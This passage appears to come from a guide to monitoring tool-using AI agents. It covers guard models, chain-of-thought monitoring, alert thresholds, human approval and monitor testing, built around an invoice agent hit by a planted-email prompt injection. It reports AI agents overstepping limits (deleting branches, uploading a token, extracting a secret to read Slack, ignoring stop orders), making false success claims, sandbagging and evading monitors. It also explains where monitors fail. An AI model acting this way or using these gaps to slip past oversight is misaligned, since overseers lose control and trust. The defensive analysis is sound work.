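Written rules can't stop every fraud like the email with false bank details. A trained model can compare such an email with the customer's question and the source of the bank details, so it may catch frauds that nobody has written a rule for. Like learned code detectors, it makes errors that are hard to predict, and it fails without the right context.

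### What the monitors read

A small classifier reads one piece of text, such as an incoming email or the model's next output, and returns a label or a score. Many of these classifiers are guard models, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines as auxiliary models specialised for safety that assess another model's inputs or outputs without modifying that model. Llama Guard is a well-known example. A classifier might flag the mail "for the auditors" as a likely prompt injection, but it would be of little use if it read only the outgoing message.

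A reviewing model is a language model that reads all or part of a trace and compares it with the user's request. Toyoda and colleagues list three parts of LlamaFirewall: a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code that the agent writes. They also describe GuardAgent, in which a model turns a safety requirement into code that checks the agent's actions.

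An anomaly detector compares a run with past runs. A simple one counts how often each tool call *aₜ* followed the previous call and gives it the score

*sₜ* = −log *P*(*aₜ* | *aₜ₋₁*)

A call that follows half the time scores 0.7, and one that follows once in a thousand times scores 6.9. If the agent almost never writes to a new address straight after searching the mailbox, the leak in the fourth problem would stand out, even though nobody had described that attack. A legitimate request would also stand out the first time a customer wanted a copy sent to her accountant. If the agent had been leaking bills for months, another leak would look normal.

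Published tests of pure anomaly detectors on agent traces seem to be rare, so a team that wants to use one would have to measure the detector's errors on its own agents' runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a related design that learns from recorded traces, judges some actions in two layers and passes the rest to a language model.

Whoever runs the model can also monitor its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. OpenAI does this for some high-risk uses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When a classifier predicts from the activations that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output and a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains a separate classifier for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The invoice team can't build such a classifier if it can access its model only through a provider's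 API.

### Reviewing the leaked bills

In the trace of the fourth problem, the agent requests at step 9 to send three bills to an outside address. TS-Guard, a model that reviews single tool calls in *ToolSafe* (2026), offers a pattern for checking this request. It computes

(*hₜ*, *vₜ*, *yₜ*, *rₜ*) = *f*(*u*, *Hₜ*, *aₜ*)

from the user's request *u*, the history *Hₜ* and the proposed call *aₜ*. The output *h* rates whether the request is harmful, *v* whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and *y* whether the call is safe, on a three-class scale. The model first writes a short analysis, *r*.

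For the invoice agent, the harness would hold the message and send the reviewing model the customer's question, steps 1 to 8 with the source of each text, and the message with its recipient and attachments. The team would add its policy that bills go only to the customer or somebody she names. A good review would return these answers:

| Question | Answer | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer's request harmful? | No | She asks about her own bills (step 2) |
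| Does the call stem from an attack in outside text? | Yes | An unknown sender wants the copy, and the customer never mentioned one (steps 2 and 8) |
| Is the call safe? | No | The bills would go to an outside address that she did not name (step 9) |

The analysis might show that the only request for a copy comes from a stranger's email. The harness then has to act on the answer by blocking the message or asking a person.

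If the customer had asked for a copy to go to that address, the last two answers would change. The model also reads the attacker's mail, and the attacker might write there that the customer has approved the copy. The harness should therefore mark outside text as untrusted and supply the customer's login and the address on file as separate fields.

### Small classifiers and large judges

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether a large language model judges a run better than a small classifier. The test covered one kind of failure, which Advani calls false success, where the agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. The invoice agent would do this if it told a customer that her corrected invoice was on its way even though the mail tool had returned an error.

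The main test used 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, Advani classified 616 as false successes by searching the agents' closing messages for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 failed runs, people agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Advani then compared simple statistical models, which use only the frequencies of words and word pairs, with five language models acting as judges. He measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. On tasks absent from training, the statistical models reached 0.83 to 0.85. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64, and only when he removed the agent's closing message. Judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof of completion. Giving them the full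 task specification did not raise the best score.

The classifier was also faster, taking 1.19 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about 4,000 milliseconds for a judge. When each flagged 10% of its test runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, and the best judge found 13% with a precision of 58%.

The two precision figures are not comparable, because the reported results imply that false successes made up almost half the runs in the judge's sample but only about 7% in the classifier's. With false successes at 7%, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of only about 11%. The classifier's reported recall of 72% may also be too high, because a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would normally have a lower recall at that flag rate. The 72% is consistent with Advani's results for a random split, where training and test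 runs can share tasks.

A second test, on 200 runs of coding agents in the AppWorld benchmark, gives little evidence against judges. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for a judge. But the agents failed in all 200 runs and admitted it in half of them. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

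The classifiers may also have learned shortcuts, as a word-frequency model did on datasets of vulnerable functions. Their AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.79–0.83. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

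The study provides little evidence about how well either kind of monitor detects harmful actions, and newer judges may do better. The invoice team can check for false success more reliably by comparing the agent's claim with the mail server's list of deliveries. A small classifier is useful for choosing which of the remaining claims a person should read.

### False alarms and delay

Guard models built for text can raise many more false alarms when they judge actions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested several on agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 2.68% when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plans.

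Another guard model, EMBGuard, raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks when it received the camera image as well as text. The image cut the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged at the planning stage from 26.76% to 18.12%, but it also made the signs of danger less prominent. The invoice team should therefore select the facts that a reviewer needs instead of sending it the whole log.

With these two guard models, harmless tasks took between 0.91 and 2.22 times as long as without a guard. The values below 1 probably come from tasks that the guard stopped early. The exact rates may not carry over to software agents.

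When *DreamGuard* (2026) scores whole runs, it counts a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step, so a long run has more chances of a false alarm. *ATBench* (2026) labels each completed run as a whole, without labelling individual steps. It can therefore measure whether a monitor recognises a harmful run, but not whether it would raise the alarm before the harm occurred.

A team can limit delay by reviewing only selected calls. At four seconds per review, checking all four tool calls in the customer's request would add 16 seconds, while checking only the outgoing email would add four. Reviewing fewer calls also reduces cost, because a model that rereads the whole trace before every call processes about as much text as the agent does.

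### Monitors on the laboratories' own coding agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that every tool call goes through a classifier, which uses a small number of extra tokens. Anthropic developed the mode partly because of its own experience with agent misbehaviour. Its internal log includes cases where one agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because the model took initiative that the user did not intend.

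The site gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's own evaluation of the classifier:

| Test set | Error | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The later stage apparently clears most of the false alarms, but also some actions it should have blocked. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases (95% interval about 9% to 30%). At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about a third of harmless runs with 100 calls would contain at least one false alarm if errors were independent (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower the share.

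Auto mode did much worse in a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 253 actions, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). The results suggest that the classifier has trouble telling exactly how far a user's permission extends, which a reviewer of the invoice agent must also judge. The 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because the testers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

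OpenAI monitors all internal tool-using traffic from GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, including training runs and evaluations. When it released Astra in September 2026, it extended similar monitoring to customers who use Codex, ChatGPT or its Responses API. It does not monitor Astra in the older Chat Completions API. For some stateless requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't connect the requests into one run or pause the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action until it has been checked, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's account doesn't give the monitor's recall, false-positive rate or number of alerts for customer traffic.

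OpenAI reports alerts from a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each used simulated tools to continue 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a service's secret token without permission and used it to read Slack messages.

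These flags are unconfirmed and may exaggerate Astra's improvement. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, so some of the drop could come from weaker detection. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that the task might be a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Serious flags still fell by about 57% when OpenAI left those tasks out.

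### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal intent that the actions do not. If the invoice agent sends bills to the wrong address, the message looks the same whether the agent obeyed a planted email or confused two customers. A line of reasoning such as "the auditors asked for a copy" would point to the email. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly in an evaluation, which nobody can tell from a lack of ability by looking only at its answers.

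OpenAI compared monitors that received only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The score combined the share of positive cases a monitor detected with the share of negative cases it cleared. Monitors that received the reasoning did substantially better than those that received only the actions. However, OpenAI expects monitoring actions alone to be enough for many highly destructive actions.

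Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. It was often shorter, sometimes empty, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned for longer, but not in every test. Sometimes a hint changed Astra's answer, but the reasoning gave an unrelated justification. Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors received only the actions, but generally lower when they received everything.

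Several developments could weaken this kind of monitoring further. Astra can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves only its actions to monitor. It also has more control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI's testers imposed a rule on the reasoning, such as alternating upper and lower case, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to.

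A model's architecture may also affect how readable its reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which repeat part of the network's computation before producing text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating the cause.

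OpenAI researchers had foreseen some of this. According to Gizmodo, several of them co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

There is still a good case for monitoring the agent's written reasoning. It catches things that actions do not show, and in most of OpenAI's tests it worked better when the model reasoned for longer. Reasoning that describes a violation is good grounds for stopping a run, but harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the run is safe. The monitor also has to work on written reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) notes that developers have mostly built guard models for prompts and final answers, and that their performance on reasoning is largely unexplored.

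The invoice team may not be able to use the agent's full reasoning, because providers do not always share it. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before its release, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to use an older model for comparison. A business that uses Astra can instead have OpenAI send the monitor's alerts to its security staff.

### When the monitor repeats the agent's mistake

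A monitor helps only if it catches the errors that the agent makes. The probability that a harmful action gets through is

*P*(harm and miss) = *P*(harm) × *P*(miss | harm)

Suppose that planted emails mislead the invoice agent in 2% of runs, and that the monitor missed 10% of harmful actions in a general test. If that rate held here, 0.2% of runs would end in undetected harm. But an email that convinced the agent may also convince a monitor with similar training. If the monitor misses 60% of these cases, the share rises to 1.2%, six times as much. (The numbers are invented.)

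Models from the same family are likely to share more errors because they share training data and methods. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the same model acted as agent and verifier, and the verifier apparently accepted most of the violations in completed tasks. Shared errors could explain this result, but it doesn't prove that they caused it, since a weak verifier from another family might have done the same.

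Evaluations can also be distorted when the evaluator and the model it judges share an origin. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models to label reviews written by other Claude models, and warns that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both Sol and Astra in its monitorability tests, so Astra's lower scores could partly reflect Sol's greater familiarity with its own style of reasoning.

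Switching to a judge from another model family may not be enough. Advani's five judges came from four companies, and none was much better than guessing. The word-based classifier, a different kind of monitor, caught partly different cases from the best judge, and a weighted combination of the two raised AUROC slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855.

For the invoice agent, a reviewing model from another family is a reasonable choice if it performs as well on the team's own traces. The written rule on recipients adds more independence because it doesn't use a model.

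## Setting alert thresholds and responses

Whether a monitor uses written rules or a trained model, the team has to decide how much suspicion triggers a response and what that response is. Both decisions depend on how rare harmful actions are, whether the company can undo them, and how many alerts people can review.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On average, the monitor flags 9.5 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones a day, so its precision is just under 1%.

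In general, if a share π of calls is harmful, a monitor with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* has a precision of

*r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)]

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* must be about *r*π, which here means one false alarm in roughly 105,000 harmless calls. A small test can't establish such a rate. Even if a monitor raises no false alarm on 10,000 harmless calls, its true rate could still be 3 in 10,000.

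Published precision figures often come from test sets in which harm is much more common than it may be in production. *StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of 60% for a language model that judges agent traces, with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of traces were harmful, a rate the paper calls realistic. If one trace in 1,000 were harmful, the same judge's precision would be 1.7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar rate, 8%, but acknowledges that this estimates how often users send malicious requests, not how often models misbehave.

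If the monitor gives scores, the team can run it on harmless calls from its own traces and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of those calls exceed. With 1,000 calls, the threshold would depend on a single call, so the team needs far more than that. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested more careful versions of this method on step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Most versions kept false alarms below the chosen rate, but the monitors that caught more wrong solutions also caught them much later.

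### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer, usually a slower and more capable model, can be used to examine just the flagged calls. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones (these rates are also invented), about 8.6 true and 20 false alerts remain. Precision rises to 30%, and overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%.

If the 90% and 2% come from a general test, this calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently. That is unlikely, because harmless calls that look harmful to the first monitor, such as sending bills to a customer's accountant at her request, are likely to look harmful to the second too. If the second monitor keeps 30% of these false alarms instead of 2%, 300 remain and precision is below 3%. In the worst case, it keeps all of them.

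The second reviewer also can't catch harmful calls that the first monitor missed. A team could instead let either monitor raise an alert on its own, but this would cause more false alarms. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, the pair would miss 0.5% of harmful calls if their errors were independent, but 5% if the weaker monitor missed every call that the better one missed.

Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Both studies tested judgements of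 text, so the exact numbers may not apply to agent monitors.

Claude Code's auto mode reviews calls in two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reads the same input but reasons before it decides. The published error rates imply that the second stage kept about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct flags. These rates include the effect of any errors the two stages share, because they come from calls that the first stage had flagged. A team should likewise measure its own second reviewer on calls that its first stage has flagged.

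### Choosing what to check, and when

The team must first decide whether to judge single calls or whole runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a run of 200 harmless calls has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. If the million daily calls came from 5,000 such runs, about 900 runs would contain a false alarm. One unusual but legitimate task can trigger the same alarm many times, so it helps to group alerts by run before anyone reviews them.

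Judging each run once avoids this accumulation, but the verdict may come after the agent has sent an email. For the invoice agent, it is better to judge each outgoing message together with the run's history so far.

A monitor can check every action or only some. Selecting calls by what they can do works better than sampling at random, because a random 1% sample of the million calls would include a harmful one on only about one day in ten. In auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and external tools go through it. The invoice team could let database queries skip the model if a written rule already compares the customer number with the login. The team should still check `fetch_page` calls, because an attacker can hide customer data in a web address.

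Random samples are just as poor at revealing what the monitor misses. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful call every two days. A reviewer who read 1,000 random unflagged calls a day would find a harmful one about every five years.

Finally, the team chooses between checking an action before it happens and checking it afterwards. A blocking check can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Written rules add almost no delay. A rule-based monitor that Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested took about 7 microseconds per trace, though it reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers altogether. Models take longer:

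- *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check, which added up to 7% of the time an average task took.
- In *Safety Sentry* (2026), a guard that gives reasons took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. Llama Guard took 0.15 seconds but gave only a verdict, so a person would have to work out the reason.
- In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, guards that make several model calls took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds per task.

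StepGuard generates about 196 tokens per check, or 196 million tokens for a million calls. If a yes-or-no filter sent it only 8.5% of those calls, the same share of harmless calls that auto mode's first stage sent on for further analysis, StepGuard would generate about 17 million tokens.

An asynchronous check runs while the agent continues. For streamed text, *SentGuard* (2026) reports that 16 blocking checks added 576 milliseconds, while running the checks during generation added about 100 milliseconds at the fastest generation speed tested. A harness can also run checks alongside read-only tool calls, but it has to hold an email until the check finishes. Checks can also run on a schedule. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a daily check designed to catch certain failures within 24 hours. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to catch them. The check raised no alerts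 in its first 12 days of live use, so its precision in live use is unknown.

### Matching the response to the action

A monitor can respond, from mildest to most severe, by logging the action, alerting somebody, asking a person before continuing, blocking the action, pausing the whole run, or revoking the agent's credentials. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for intervening before it happens.

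In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility for tool calls, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosure to outsiders. They count an action as exactly reversible only if someone has fully recorded the earlier state, the agent or its user can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A leaked bill fails the last condition even if the company has a backup. By default, their software refers calls in class R2 or above to a person. Once the session has read data, it also reclassifies any call that can send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

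Waghmare and Sufi applied these rules to 2,158 recorded runs. The rules would have stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify that action, while a simpler rule that asked before every write caught 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web requests as a possible way to send data out. Classifying tools also takes judgement. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the original list. The invoice team has few enough tools to classify them by hand:

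| Action | Can the company undo it? | Normal treatment | If the monitor flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bills or search the mailbox | Nothing changes, but the agent now holds the data | Log | Alert, or block if the customer number doesn't match the login |
| Fetch a web page | Not if the address carried data out | Check the host first | Block |
| Edit an invoice template | Yes, from a saved copy | Save a copy, then log | Alert, and restore if necessary |
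| Send bills to the address on file | No | Check before sending | Hold and ask |
| Send bills to any other address | No | Ask | Block |
| Start an unexpected program | Often unclear | Block | Pause the run and revoke credentials |

The response should also depend on how reliable the alert is. At 1% precision, revoking credentials after every alert would cut off harmless work about 1,000 times a day. The team should reserve automatic revocation for signals with very few false alarms, such as `fetch_page` starting a second program.

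Blocking is less disruptive if the agent can continue. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the process ends if nobody is available. The limit matters because retries also give a hijacked agent more chances to get past the monitor. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful attempt, at least one of three attempts gets through about 27% of the time.

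### When people approve without reading

Asking a person for approval helps only if they read the request. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans, according to Anthropic. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so users aren't necessarily careless just because they approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

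This is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail, but the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

People outside the software industry also approve many actions they did not ask for. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Those who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", which left most decisions until the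 prompts appeared. Some approvals may reflect real preferences, since one of the out-of-task actions was buying $12 of travel insurance.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. A request from the invoice agent should therefore show the recipient, the attachments, where the address came from and whether the company can undo the action.

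Sending reviewers more requests can make them less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes less reliable with each additional one. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire this way, so it illustrates the risk without measuring it in people.

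Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. At that rate, 5,000 runs a day would produce nearly 8,000 requests, or more than 130 hours of review at one minute each. A team should set the threshold so that its reviewers can read every request carefully, and use written rules to settle routine cases. To check that reviewers stay alert, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval.

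### Stopping the agent and recovering

An agent may not stop when told to. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop. The stop control has to work outside the model, by preventing the harness from running any more tools and revoking the agent's access to the mail server and database. It also has to stop sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages.

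At the invoice company, the customer-service manager and the security engineer on duty should each be able to stop the agent without anyone else's permission. Only someone who has read the trace should be able to restart it.

To recover, the team needs a copy of the files or data from before the agent changed them. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that makes such copies before overwriting files or writing to a database. It recommends human approval for external actions that a copy cannot reverse, such as sending email. Restoring a copy can destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing an agent's creation of a database table also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The team should therefore check for later changes before restoring anything.

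The harness also has to save the state of the run, including the conversation, pending approvals, software versions and every completed external action. Without the record of completed actions, an agent restored to an earlier point might send the same invoice twice. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log of irreversible calls that survives the restoration. If the restored agent repeats a call, it receives the recorded result and the tool does not run again. If the call differs, for example in its recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run. After a prompt injection, the team must remove the planted mail from the saved conversation, or the agent may follow its instructions again.

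### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes it. A new model may make more calls per task, and a new tool may produce actions that the monitor has no data on. The users may also change. If the company starts advertising the agent to accountants, messages to new addresses become common, and a monitor that scores them as suspicious raises more false alarms. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, a million calls produce 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

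After a system changes, its old alert threshold may no longer fit, even if its accuracy is similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends revalidating the controls after any change to the model, prompt or tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and recording in advance which error rates are acceptable.

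Drift alarms need careful calibration. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a threshold meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but an unchanged agent exceeded it about 90% of the time. The threshold did not account for the greater chance variation in the production sample, which had 100 runs compared with 500 in the reference sample. Simulating comparisons with the same two sample sizes corrected the error.

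The team should track alerts per 1,000 calls for each tool and the share of alerts that reviewers confirm. A sudden drop deserves as much attention as a rise, because a renamed field can stop a rule from firing. The team should not let software automatically raise the threshold to keep the number of alerts constant, because a wave of attacks would then make the monitor less sensitive during those attacks.

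## Testing a monitor and finding what it misses

If a monitor raises no alerts, the agent may be behaving well, or the monitor may have stopped working. To find out which, the team has to test the monitor on cases with known answers.

### A test procedure

The invoice team can test its monitor in five steps.

1. Replay harmless traffic to count false alarms. Use recorded runs that a person has checked, including unusual but legitimate ones, such as a customer who wants her bills sent to her accountant. A replay can't show how the agent reacts to a block, so some of these tasks should also run live in a test environment.
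2. Seed violations to measure recall. Copy harmless runs and change one detail in each, such as the recipient or the customer number. The monitor should flag the changed run and clear the original. Somebody who did not write the rules should choose the changes. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 79% to 96%.
3. Try every path in the coverage checklist. Perform a harmless, marked action on each one, then look for the mark in the monitor's log.
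4. Break the monitor, then overload it. Stop its process, cut its connection to the log server and delay its answers. Each time, check that the harness holds outgoing emails.
5. Time the whole response. Note when the action happened, when the monitor flagged it, when the alert reached a person and when that person stopped the agent. Repeat this at night and on a weekend.

Unless a team also runs the monitor on the unchanged tasks, it can mistake the monitor's usual firing rate for recall. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as another city or another patient's number. This raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The part of a rule-based monitor that reacts to tool errors fired on 3.2% of the changed runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without the change. There is therefore no sign that it detected the wrong arguments,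 although the 3.2% alone would look like low recall.

An overloaded monitor can fall behind quickly. Suppose the team runs ten copies of a reviewing model and each check takes four seconds, so together they handle 2.5 checks per second. If three calls per second need checking, 1,800 are waiting after an hour, and a new call waits 12 minutes. A harness that lets calls through after a time limit would by then be letting them through unchecked.

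### Comparing the monitor with random alarms

A monitor that withholds some of an agent's answers will reduce the number of wrong ones even if it picks them at random. If a share *w* of answers is wrong and the monitor withholds a random share *a*, the share of tasks with a wrong answer falls to

*w*(1 − *a*)

Gurram compared a monitor with this baseline on tasks that used simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. The monitor withheld an answer after two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

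| Agent's model | Answers withheld | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong, with monitor | Wrong, random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut wrong answers by 23 percentage points, but about 19 of those points came from answering less often and only about 4 from telling good answers from bad. With the three open-weight models, withholding answers at random would have left fewer wrong answers than the monitor did.

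Testing each rule separately shows where the 4 points came from. For GPT-4o-mini, 85% of the answers withheld after tool errors would have been wrong, well above the 56% expected by chance. The rule about unsupported numbers reached only 24%, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as numbers that needed a source. A team with these results would keep the tool-error rule and drop or repair the other.

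Even the 4 points depend on how Gurram decided which answers were wrong. The labels in the table come from a crude text match between the answer and a description of the task, and they agreed with human judgement no better than chance. Gurram later rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with a program that recomputes the right answer from the tools. On the 475 tasks the program could check, the monitor withheld 186 answers. The agent had got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor, while 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it, and random withholding would have left about 88. Some of the difference is chance variation between runs, but Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools.

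The same comparison works for monitors that detect harm. A random monitor flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. For the general policies that Kekatos and colleagues replayed on banking tasks, recall exceeded the false-positive rate by only about 18 percentage points. Chance is too easy a baseline for a monitor that flags only 0.1% of harmless calls. The invoice team should compare such a monitor with a simple rule, such as holding every message to an address not on file. If a reviewing model catches no more seeded leaks than this rule for the same number of approval requests, the team does not need the model.

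### Failures that raise no alarm

A monitor can also pass its tests at release and then fail unnoticed in use. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which part of a production agent failed while its automated checks showed no problem. The study covers one small system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer for one operator. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Somebody reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks.

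Several of the failures were in the monitoring itself. One watchdog program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing checked that it was running. During a nine-hour outage, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another wrote a warning to a log without alerting anybody, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the service worked. In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing because the operating system denied access to the disk. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

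A language model can turn an error into a plausible story, which makes the error hard to notice. In one incident, error messages ended up in the material for a daily digest, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The system sent it to the user. A monitor that checked only whether the digest arrived on time would have reported success.

Wu's remedy is to introduce the violation that each new check should catch and confirm that the check fires. When one new check did not fire in such a test, the investigation found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The invoice team can do the same in production by sending a marked test message once a day to an outside address it controls, and raising an alarm through a separate channel if no alert arrives.

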